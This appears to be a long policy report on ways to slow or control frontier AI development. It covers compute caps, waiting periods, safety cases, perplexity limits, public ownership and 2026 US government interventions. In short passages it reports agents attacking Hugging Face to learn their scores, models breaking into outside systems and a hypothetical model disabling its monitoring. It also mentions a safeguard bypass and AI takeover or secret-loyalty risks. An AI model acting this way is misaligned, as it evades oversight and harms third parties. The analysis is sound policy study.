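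Six weeks may still matter a lot commercially, since customers can switch to a rival's newer product in that time. The delay may also help by improving security, even if it hardly changes when dangerous abilities arrive. Lifland considers the 14-day wait useful practice for a longer one. Neither company has to continue, though, and the one under more competitive pressure will be more tempted to stop.

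### Research compute caps

A waiting period limits the tools but not the amount of research, while a research compute cap does the reverse. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, imagine a company that uses 64% of its computing power to make AI more capable and 19% to serve customers. Under a cap of about 20%, customers would get 51%, and safety research and the software that screens for misuse would also get more. The company could sell much of the computing power it could no longer use for research, so a cap should cost it far less than a shutdown.

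To comply, a company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, the type of chip and how long it ran. It would convert the hours into a common unit, because one new chip can do the work of several old ones. AI tools and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by whether they contributed to capability. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. AI agents that design experiments or write training code also run on chips, so the cap would limit their work as well as the experiments.

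Deciding which jobs fall under the cap is harder than counting them. Larsen and Dean include any work that makes AI more capable, even if the work also makes AI safer, and they admit that there are many edge cases. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for instance, is good for both safety and sales. If this training counts towards the cap, companies have less reason to do it, but if it is exempt, they will describe a lot of ordinary product work as safety research. The logs also cover only the chips that the auditor knows about, so officials would need an independent count of companies' chips, perhaps from chip sales, data-centre leases and electricity use.

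Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a phase of extremely rapid self-improvement) by a year. They think that is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use the year to arrange something more durable. The estimate makes a cap look far stronger than a 60-day wait, but the estimate depends on companies complying from the first day and on auditors catching those that don't.

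A percentage limit also becomes looser as companies grow. Going from 64% to 15% cuts research computing by a factor of about 4.3, but if a company's total computing power doubled every year, its research computing would return to the old level in about two years. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a fixed amount as one alternative, such as 10% of what companies spent at the end of 2026.

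California legislators are considering a bill that combines a cap with a waiting period. State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 on December 8, 2026. Both limits would start on April 1, 2027, for developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous year. The bill doesn't yet specify the cap's percentage or the number of days in the waiting period. The waiting period would begin when the developer last changed a model's weights. Until it ended, the developer could train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but could not use the model's output to materially improve its design or training of frontier models.

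Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but their paper, *Analyzing SB 27* (2026), describes several ways around it. The most serious is that both limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Methods improve so quickly that a new model below that threshold may be better than the larger, months-old models that the waiting period would allow. A company could therefore use small, new models for its research and hardly slow down. Start-ups could also use a large developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the results might reach the developer.

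Independent checks of the companies' computing reports would also come late, starting only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Lifland and colleagues expect AI research to be fully automated in 2027. If they are right, the most important period would be over before anyone outside the companies had checked the figures. Each developer could also choose how to count its operations, and would naturally prefer the method that made its research share look smallest.

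### Compute caps or safety cases

Amodei would rely more on having the government block models that reach certain levels of capability unless their safety and security had improved to match. In practice, a company would submit a safety case, and development would stop until officials or auditors accepted it.

The advantage of tying permission to a safety case is that the limit depends on the danger. A cap slows careful and careless companies equally, and neither is allowed to move faster if it improves its monitoring. Requiring a safety case rewards that improvement, and it wouldn't hold back a model that clearly posed little risk, such as one that is somewhat better at translation.

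Westover believes that nobody can yet make a compelling safety case, even in theory, for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to decide by intuition, under heavy pressure to let development continue. They might approve dangerous models, and companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. Vague standards would also let auditors treat one company more leniently than another.

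Westover also objects to waiting until a model is too dangerous to deploy before slowing down. A company should start well before that point, since its efforts to stop may work less well than expected. Thieves may also steal its methods long before then. And other companies or countries will find a promise to stop later harder to believe than a slowdown now, because a company that has already slowed down can show what it has given up.

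Some of these objections apply to a narrower rule than Amodei's. His risk assessments would cover security, and the government could refuse permission for training as well as deployment. He also wants the waiting period, which would apply whether or not anyone had found a danger. The objection that auditors can't tell a good safety case from a bad one does apply to his plan, and the weaknesses METR found in Anthropic's February risk report support it.

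The disagreement is largely about how good risk assessment is today. If auditors could reliably recognise a dangerous model, safety cases would waste less time than a cap. As long as they can't, a rule that only requires officials to count chips or days is more likely to slow development. Westover treats caps and waiting periods as stopgaps while researchers develop better risk assessment, so safety cases could still be used later. Westover concedes that safety-case rules might pause development long enough for an adversary to build powerful AI first. A cap could do the same if nobody knew when to lift it.

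### Perplexity as a measure of capability

Numbers of chips and days are proxies for capability, which a ceiling would limit directly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a November 22 paper by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a measure of capability. It argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. Let p₁ be the probability the model gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ the probability it gave to the correct second token, and so on for N tokens. Then

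perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the correct tokens. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, the average is −ln(1/4), or about 1.386, and the perplexity is exp(1.386), or 4. The model is then as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 on two tokens also give a perplexity of 4, because their negative logarithms average to the same 1.386. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 has a perplexity of 1.

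OpenAI reports log-perplexity, also called loss, which is the average before taking the exponential. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main figures, and the perplexities and typical probabilities below follow from them.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
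| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | About 50% |

Only about ten percentage points on this scale separate an early chatbot from a model that can do original mathematics, so a limit would have to be very precise. It would also have to be set soon, because models have begun to move along the scale much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

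Perplexity has a clear advantage over limits based on computing power because it reflects gains from better methods as well as from more chips. A METR employee, speaking personally, made this point in a reaction quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase.

Perplexity is an incomplete measure of danger, though, because it describes the model after pre-training, and post-training can add a great deal of capability. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Don't Worry About the Vase likewise finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set in 2023 might not have stopped anything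 OpenAI did in that period, including most of its work on reasoning models.

No one knows in advance which abilities will appear at which score. Pachocki writes that he doesn't know what abilities will appear in the 0.68–0.70 range, and that developers may not be testing for them today. OpenAI also uses its own software code as the test text, and a good score on code is at best indirect evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

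Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but identified three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The Rupture Brief reports that one of his concerns is that companies unable to go further in pre-training would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. That seems plausible, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for its score, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how OpenAI would score them.

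Kaplan also points out that each company tests on its own code, so the scores aren't comparable. They might not be comparable even if the companies used the same text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 225. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75, so the second appears to have passed the level at which OpenAI's models began doing original mathematics.

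Officials could correct for this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would also need a common text that no company had seen, since a developer could train its model on a public text and improve the model's score without making the model more capable. An outside examiner would have to keep the text secret and test each company's model on it before post-training. This is technically feasible, but the examiner would need access to some of the companies' most valuable files, and the finished models would have to be tested too.

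### Can a limit that moves still bind?

OpenAI proposes limits that would change over time, not a permanent ceiling. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before crossing it. For example, they might have to develop a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects those monitors to become less reliable as models improve. The next limit would have its own conditions. In its November 30 statement, OpenAI likewise refers to "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes concluded from this phrase that there are no limits.

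Limits in other industries have changed over time and still restrained companies. American rules long required airliners with two engines to stay within 60 minutes' flight of a suitable airport, in case one engine failed. The Federal Aviation Administration began to allow 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, for aircraft and airlines with good enough records. Each version of the limit still determined which routes an airline could fly with these aircraft. The limit worked because the regulator decided when to extend it, and because engine failures are easy to count.

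OpenAI's proposal so far has neither feature. It names a range in which new abilities may appear but no first limit, and its milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, is much vaguer than a failure rate. In an interview published on December 7, Pachocki said that the industry "must establish a stopping point". But The Rupture Brief found no outside checks in either of OpenAI's essays, so the company about to reach a limit would also judge whether it could pass it. Downes's objection would be much weaker if developers wrote down the number and the conditions beforehand and someone else decided whether they had met them. Otherwise, each company could reach the limit, declare its safeguards sufficient and continue at the same speed.

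## Public ownership and a single public project

Vetoes and speed limits restrict what private owners may do with frontier models. A government could instead become an owner, by holding shares in a developer or by building frontier models in its own project. Ownership alone doesn't give the state a say in critical decisions, however. A government could also take control of developers step by step without buying anything.

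| Form | Who decides on a training run | Who decides on a release |
|---|---|---|
| A 5% stake | The company's executives | The company's executives |
| A special share | The executives, with a state veto if the share's terms include one | The same |
| Half of the voting shares | The executives, under a board the state helps to choose | The same |
| Contracts, security rules and emergency powers | The company on paper, officials when they use their leverage | The same |
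| A national project | A director whom the government appoints | The president |
| A multinational laboratory | The member states together | The member states together |

### Shares, votes and vetoes

Shareholders of an American company receive any dividends and vote on a few large matters, chiefly who sits on the board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive, whose staff decide, without consulting shareholders, what to train. A 5% owner therefore has 5% of the votes on who supervises the people making that decision.

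In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, but it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), the shares had risen by nearly 400% by July, but the government gained no formal say in which chips Intel makes.

A special share, or golden share, bars a company from taking certain steps without the holder's consent, though it may pay the holder nothing. Britain kept such shares in several companies it privatised in the 1980s, mainly to prevent foreign takeovers. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. The president can use it to stop U.S. Steel from moving its headquarters or shifting production abroad.

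A special share in an AI developer could require the government's consent for a large training run, for using a new model in AI research, or for a release. This would give the government a contractual veto, but only over the company that issued the share. Unless the terms include standards and a right of appeal, officials could use the veto for any reason. Nippon Steel accepted such a share because it needed government approval to buy U.S. Steel, but an AI developer that needs no approval has little reason to agree to one.

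### Altman's 5% and the alternatives

Altman has offered ordinary shares. Under his plan, every leading US developer would give 5% of its equity to a national fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil revenues. OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake*. If the fund paid out 5% of that each year, every American would receive about $6 a year. Asianet Newsable reports that Altman first pitched the idea to the Trump administration in 2025 and that Trump confirmed talks in June 2026. Later that month, *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) described Trump's interest in government stakes in AI companies more generally.

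The stake would bring very little influence. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, so even a much larger shareholder could not choose them.

The stake would, however, give the government a financial interest in whether OpenAI may release a model, as Axios pointed out. If a blocked release cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the public's stake would lose about $4.3 billion. That is a conflict of interest, but a fairly small one for a government that spends around $7 trillion a year. The 21% federal corporate tax already gives the government a larger claim on a profitable company's earnings than the stake would, and governments restrict cigarettes despite collecting tax on them.

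The conflict would be much larger under the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders filed in June. Tom's Hardware reports that the bill seeks 50% of the voting shares of US AI companies, and that Sanders's office valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion, enough for a $1,000 annual dividend for every American. If the state voted these shares itself, it could defeat any proposal that needed a majority, and it could pass its own with the support of just one other shareholder. It could help remove directors who had let a company train models carelessly. But the state would also have a greater interest in the companies' success, because a 10% fall in their value would cost the fund $700 billion and households would notice the smaller dividend.

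Participants in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggested that Altman might be trying to win over the public or Trump, or to secure government contracts. He wrote around the same time that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules", although a 5% stake would give them money but little power to make rules. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part. In October, VandeHei and Allen's *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (2026) still described the plan as preliminary and likely to need congressional approval.

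Anthropic chose to share its equity without involving the state. On October 18, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) committed 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. VandeHei and Allen calculate that at a hypothetical valuation of $2 trillion, the first 5% would be worth $100 billion, more than the Gates Foundation's endowment. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups directly. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes it as "a new entity within the company", so Anthropic decides who benefits and the government gets no votes.

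Buying Anthropic's ordinary shares wouldn't give the government much control either. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the voting power through a separate class of stock, and that ordinary shareholders may have little practical influence. The founders' stock is much like a special share, except that they hold it instead of the government.

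### Soft nationalisation

A government can also gain control of a company without owning any of it. This is called soft nationalisation, and it would probably happen gradually. First, the state becomes a major customer. If the armed forces provide a third of a developer's revenue, executives will hesitate to refuse when officials ask them to adapt a model or postpone a release. Classified work then brings security rules, under which officials decide which employees may see a model's weights and which buildings are secure enough to hold them. Officials could extend these rules to all frontier training. In an emergency, the US president can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies put government orders ahead of commercial ones. Such an order could reserve much of a developer's computing power for a military model.

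The courts set some limits. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. But officials can exert a lot of control over companies without seizing them.

The company would still formally decide about training and release, but who actually decided would vary from case to case, and outsiders might not know. If officials pressed for a release that went badly, they could say the company had approved it, and the company could say it had little choice. These powers also suit a government that wants more AI sooner. Purchases and priority orders speed up production, and security rules protect the weights from theft, but none of these measures involves testing whether a model is safe.

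### A national project

Full nationalisation would move AI development itself into the state. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would start such a project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. He expected the core researchers to move to a secure site, perhaps under a joint venture between the government, the AI developers and cloud companies. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reports that in November 2024 a US commission on relations with China urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as able as people at most mental tasks. Two years later, frontier development is still private.

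The original Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, relied on private contractors such as the chemical company DuPont, but an army general ran it and the president decided how to use the result. In an AI version, a government-appointed director would decide on training runs, and the president would decide on any release. The public might never get access to the best models, because a project built for military advantage doesn't need to sell them.

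Someone outside the project would also have to check its work. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it until Congress decided in 1974 to split these tasks between two agencies. An AI project that approved its own safety cases would have the same conflict of interest and would operate with more secrecy.

### A multinational laboratory

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023 that several states share this authority in a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution permitted to develop advanced AI. Member states would forbid such work everywhere else, leave narrow systems alone and share the benefits. They would decide together whether to train and release advanced models, and no company could do either. The proposal deliberately sets aside whether governments would agree to this. If the United States or China refused to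 join, the consortium would be just another competitor in developing advanced AI.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (January 2026), a set of research notes, looks for a form of international AGI project that governments might accept. Will MacAskill's contribution, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English, though he presents it as work in progress. Forethought also discusses Intelsat, an international body that ran communications satellites from 1964, as a possible model. An AI project modelled on Intelsat would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon.

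Intelsat's voting rule is also a useful model. Members' votes depended on how much they invested, and the United States began with about 61%. But major decisions also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. Under this rule, the United States on its own could stop a training run but would need allies to start one. That would probably be easier for Washington to accept than one vote per country, and it would give the allies more than an advisory role.

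States could bargain fiercely over votes because they might be dividing control of a de facto world government. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to build AGI could become one if AI then improved itself fast enough.

### One project or several

One argument for a single project is that it would avoid the unilateralist's curse. Merging five developers that each have a 10% chance of taking a dangerous step into one equally careful project would cut the total risk from 41% to 10%. However, rules that cut each developer's risk to 2% would also reduce the total to about 10% with all five still operating (1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 10%). So a government that can regulate well has less need to merge the developers.

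Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, argues that a merger would end the race between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. The merger would also remove some useful rivalry, since competitors have reasons to scrutinise one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

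Security would probably improve, because there would be fewer systems to protect and the state could use its best defences. But a single project would also be a more valuable target, and attackers might start earlier, before the defences were ready. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several companies or require them to secure themselves.

A single public project would also make it clearer who was responsible. Legislators would know whom to question, and the project's director couldn't blame a domestic rival for the pace. But legislators would still need to see inside the project, which would be difficult if it were secret.

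Hadshar and Davidson mainly object that a single project would concentrate power. Competing developers have the expertise to recognise malpractice and a motive to expose it. They also try to sell better products to more people, which gives the public access to capable AI. A single project would face neither pressure, and it would work closely with a government led by a single president. A small group might keep the best systems to itself and use them to seize power. Someone might also give the systems secret loyalties, so that they covertly serve that person, and there would be fewer independent experts to discover it.

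Designers could give the project outside oversight and let many companies sell adapted versions of its models. But Hadshar and Davidson doubt that these safeguards would last, because only policy would keep them in place, whereas competition puts pressure on companies directly, since those that ignore their competitors lose business. Their best guess, which they stress is uncertain, is that a single project would do more harm than good. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who thinks misalignment is much more dangerous than a coup could accept most of their analysis and still prefer a single project.

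They also describe two arrangements in between. In the first, a central project would do only the pre-training and safety testing, then share models nearly as capable as its best ones with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. In the second, several developers would continue, but each would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. The second option amounts to the veto on training that Amodei requested in November 2026. It deals directly with the dangerous step, training more capable models, and leaves several developers to act as a check on one another and on the state.

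### The Manhattan Trap

A single American project that combined all Western computing power might lengthen the American lead over China, which would leave more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But Hadshar and Davidson expect that China might respond by centralising its own development, trying harder to steal the model weights, or even blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A government that had justified its project by the need to beat China would also find it hard to pause.

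Katzke and Futerman go further. They adopt the assumptions of people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, and argue that these assumptions make the race self-defeating:

1. The first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. This requires a leap in capability too sudden for rivals to match or prevent, and a system that can overcome even nuclear deterrents.
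2. States understand this and put their own survival first. Otherwise they would have no reason to race.
3. A rival would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might steal the model and keep up, or attack data centres and chip factories before the project finished. Better security against theft makes an attack more likely.
4. The system would be unusually hard to control, because a sudden leap leaves little time to adapt safety methods. If it could defeat foreign armies, losing control of it would be catastrophic for its makers too.
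5. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower everyone else in their own country. A project meant to protect democracy might end it.
6. Each state should therefore prefer mutual restraint to racing, and should race only if it expects the other to.

The third step has three possible exceptions. The rival might not realise what superintelligence means, but that contradicts the second step. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given the size of its data centres. Or the rival might hold off because it thought it could still win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

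Katzke and Futerman call the resulting situation a trust dilemma. They assign mutual restraint a value of 10 for each state and a mutual race a value of 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. (Read in the usual way, their table swaps the last two values, but that contradicts their explanation and is probably a slip.) If p is the chance that the other state holds back, then on average

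restraint is worth 10p, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

Restraint is better if p is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. Inspections would therefore not have to be perfect, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that cooperation is achievable. But the threshold depends heavily on the values used to calculate it.

| Value of racing alone | Value of being left behind | Restraint is better if the chance that the other holds back exceeds |
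|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 11% |
| 9 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −20 | 72% |
| 11 | 0 | No chance is high enough |

The third row seems closer to their assumptions than the first. They assume that states see being at a rival's mercy as the worst outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the first row, where its value is only slightly below that of a dangerous race. In the third row's case, inspections would have to be quite good. The last row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It describes a leader who believes the system would be easy to control and who doesn't mind having so much power. Inspections alone would not reassure such a leader's rivals, because this leader would want to race even if sure they were holding back.

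The argument is about a race, so it is weaker against some public projects than others. If AI improves gradually, the first premise is false, and a state gains less from winning or from attacking the leader. A government might also set up a project to improve security or slow development down, although other states would see the same data centres and might not believe that this was its purpose. A laboratory that included the main rivals would remove much of the reason for an attack. It would still have to keep its models under control, and the member states would have to prevent the people running it from taking power.

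## What the US government has done without a new law

During 2026 the US government changed several developers' decisions, sometimes by using laws written for other purposes and sometimes just by asking. It did not build its own frontier models or obtain a statutory veto over anyone else's.

| Case in 2026 | Lever | Decision affected | Timing | Who could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-access order, June | Voluntary framework | When and to whom a developer releases a model | Up to 30 days per model | Nobody, since the order creates no enforceable rights |
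| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Export controls | Whether two models stay available | Took effect within hours and lasted 19 days | Anthropic, on narrow grounds |
| GPT-5.6, June | A request | Who gets the model first | Before general release | Nobody, since there was no order |
| Incident reports, October | A public demand | What companies disclose and repair | Weeks after a voluntary accord | Unclear until officials try to enforce it |
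| Cryptography, December | A request | Whether to continue a line of research | No pause announced by December 5 | Nobody, since there was no order |
| Military use of Claude | Supply-chain designation | The terms on which the Pentagon uses a model | Still in force in mid-November | Anthropic, in two courts |

### Early access for up to 30 days

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on frontier models on May 21 but abruptly pulled back, worried that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The May draft gave officials up to 90 days with a new model, and some in the industry wanted 14. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the version he signed on June 2 allows 30 days.

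The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mainly with computer security. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, uses a classified test to decide whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order doesn't stop developers from using the model internally during the 30 days, so the review doesn't slow AI research.

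The order also states that it should not be read as authorising a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service's July briefing for Congress, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), identified ways a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also described a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as keeping models in line with human values, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks.

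The framework that officials completed in early August exempts open-weight models made by American companies, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). Only closed models with state-of-the-art hacking ability need a review, which will probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX. The exemption may help American companies compete, but it is hard to justify on safety grounds. A review before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, because a developer can switch off a closed model but nobody can recall published weights.

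The administration has kept the framework confidential. On September 9, a group of advocates asked the president to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In early November, officials were still refusing to release information (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). The government has good reasons to classify a test that shows how to attack real systems, but they don't apply to the procedure or the deadlines. A commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* pointed out that most employees at AI companies have no security clearance. So some of the engineers who build the models may not be allowed to know what the government is testing.

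### The export-control letter

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a much stronger power. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that, by the company's account, required it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

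The government didn't publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which cover certain information as well as physical goods. Under them, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

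How well the regulations fit depends on what Anthropic was supposedly exporting. There are three possibilities:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest case, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees, including some of the researchers who might be needed to fix the fault.
- **Dangerous outputs.** Instructions for a cyberattack arguably count as controlled technology. Whether that justifies a ban on all foreign use depends on how well the company's filters work.
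- **Any use of the model.** The rules have not traditionally treated remote use of American software as an export. In January the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't go that far.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog raises the further difficulty that the Commerce Department's export bureau does not itself treat merely potential access to technology as a release, and a model's future outputs don't exist yet. The department could in principle have put the models on its control list, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

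Anthropic and the government also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow trick that revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. A neutral laboratory could have run the same attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and reported the results, but no law required anyone to do so. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models.

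The department lifted the restriction on July 1. Before then, Anthropic would have had difficulty challenging it in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the ordinary rules under which judges review federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but it can't easily make them defend their evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) found that the order worried other developers and their customers too.

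The letter also restricted internal use, which the federal government has otherwise not restricted, but it did so by nationality. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic without permanent residence could not use Mythos 5 to repair the safeguards, although an American colleague could still use it to help build its successor.

### Requests instead of orders

Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. Officials got the restriction they wanted without sending a letter. The company acted under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Anthropic's models had by then been offline for 14 days.

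Anthropic and OpenAI used to decide who got early access to their strongest hacking models. By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could have the newest ones, according to two people quoted in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. A staged release can be sensible because banks or power grid operators can fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. But it also gives the chosen companies an advantage over their competitors, who have no published criteria to meet and no decision to challenge.

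The cryptography case goes further because it concerns research and not just release. Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the government first. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA wanted the companies to pause such work and leave any more of it to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause, but the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

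The NSA made similar requests decades ago, when university researchers began to publish work on codes. In 1981 a study group that included NSA officials recommended that authors voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. The agency's advice is valuable because it knows more about codebreaking than almost any other regulator could. But it also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, and may gain from a weakness that stays secret. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies.

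### The White House accord

By September, companies had disclosed several incidents in which their models broke into outside systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four at Anthropic alone. The administration responded with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on September 29. The accord consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

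webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. The signatories believe that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company is to set up four layers of controls.

| Layer | Task | Who would learn of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capability and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking other systems | The staff who run the controls |
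| Internal review team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | The same company's managers and board |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | The board committee |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers and make sure that problems are fixed | The board |

The layers resemble those at a large bank, where business units manage their own risks, a separate team checks them, and auditors report to the board. But *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that, unlike at a bank, no public authority receives the reports or imposes sanctions. House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but didn't specify any.

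Suppose an auditor finds that a new model sometimes disables its monitoring software. The auditor tells the board committee, which should make sure the company fixes the problem. But the accord sets no deadline for the fix, and the company doesn't have to stop using the model in the meantime or tell anyone outside the company. Each company chooses its own auditor. The board members must be independent, but they still owe duties to a company that may lose money by waiting.

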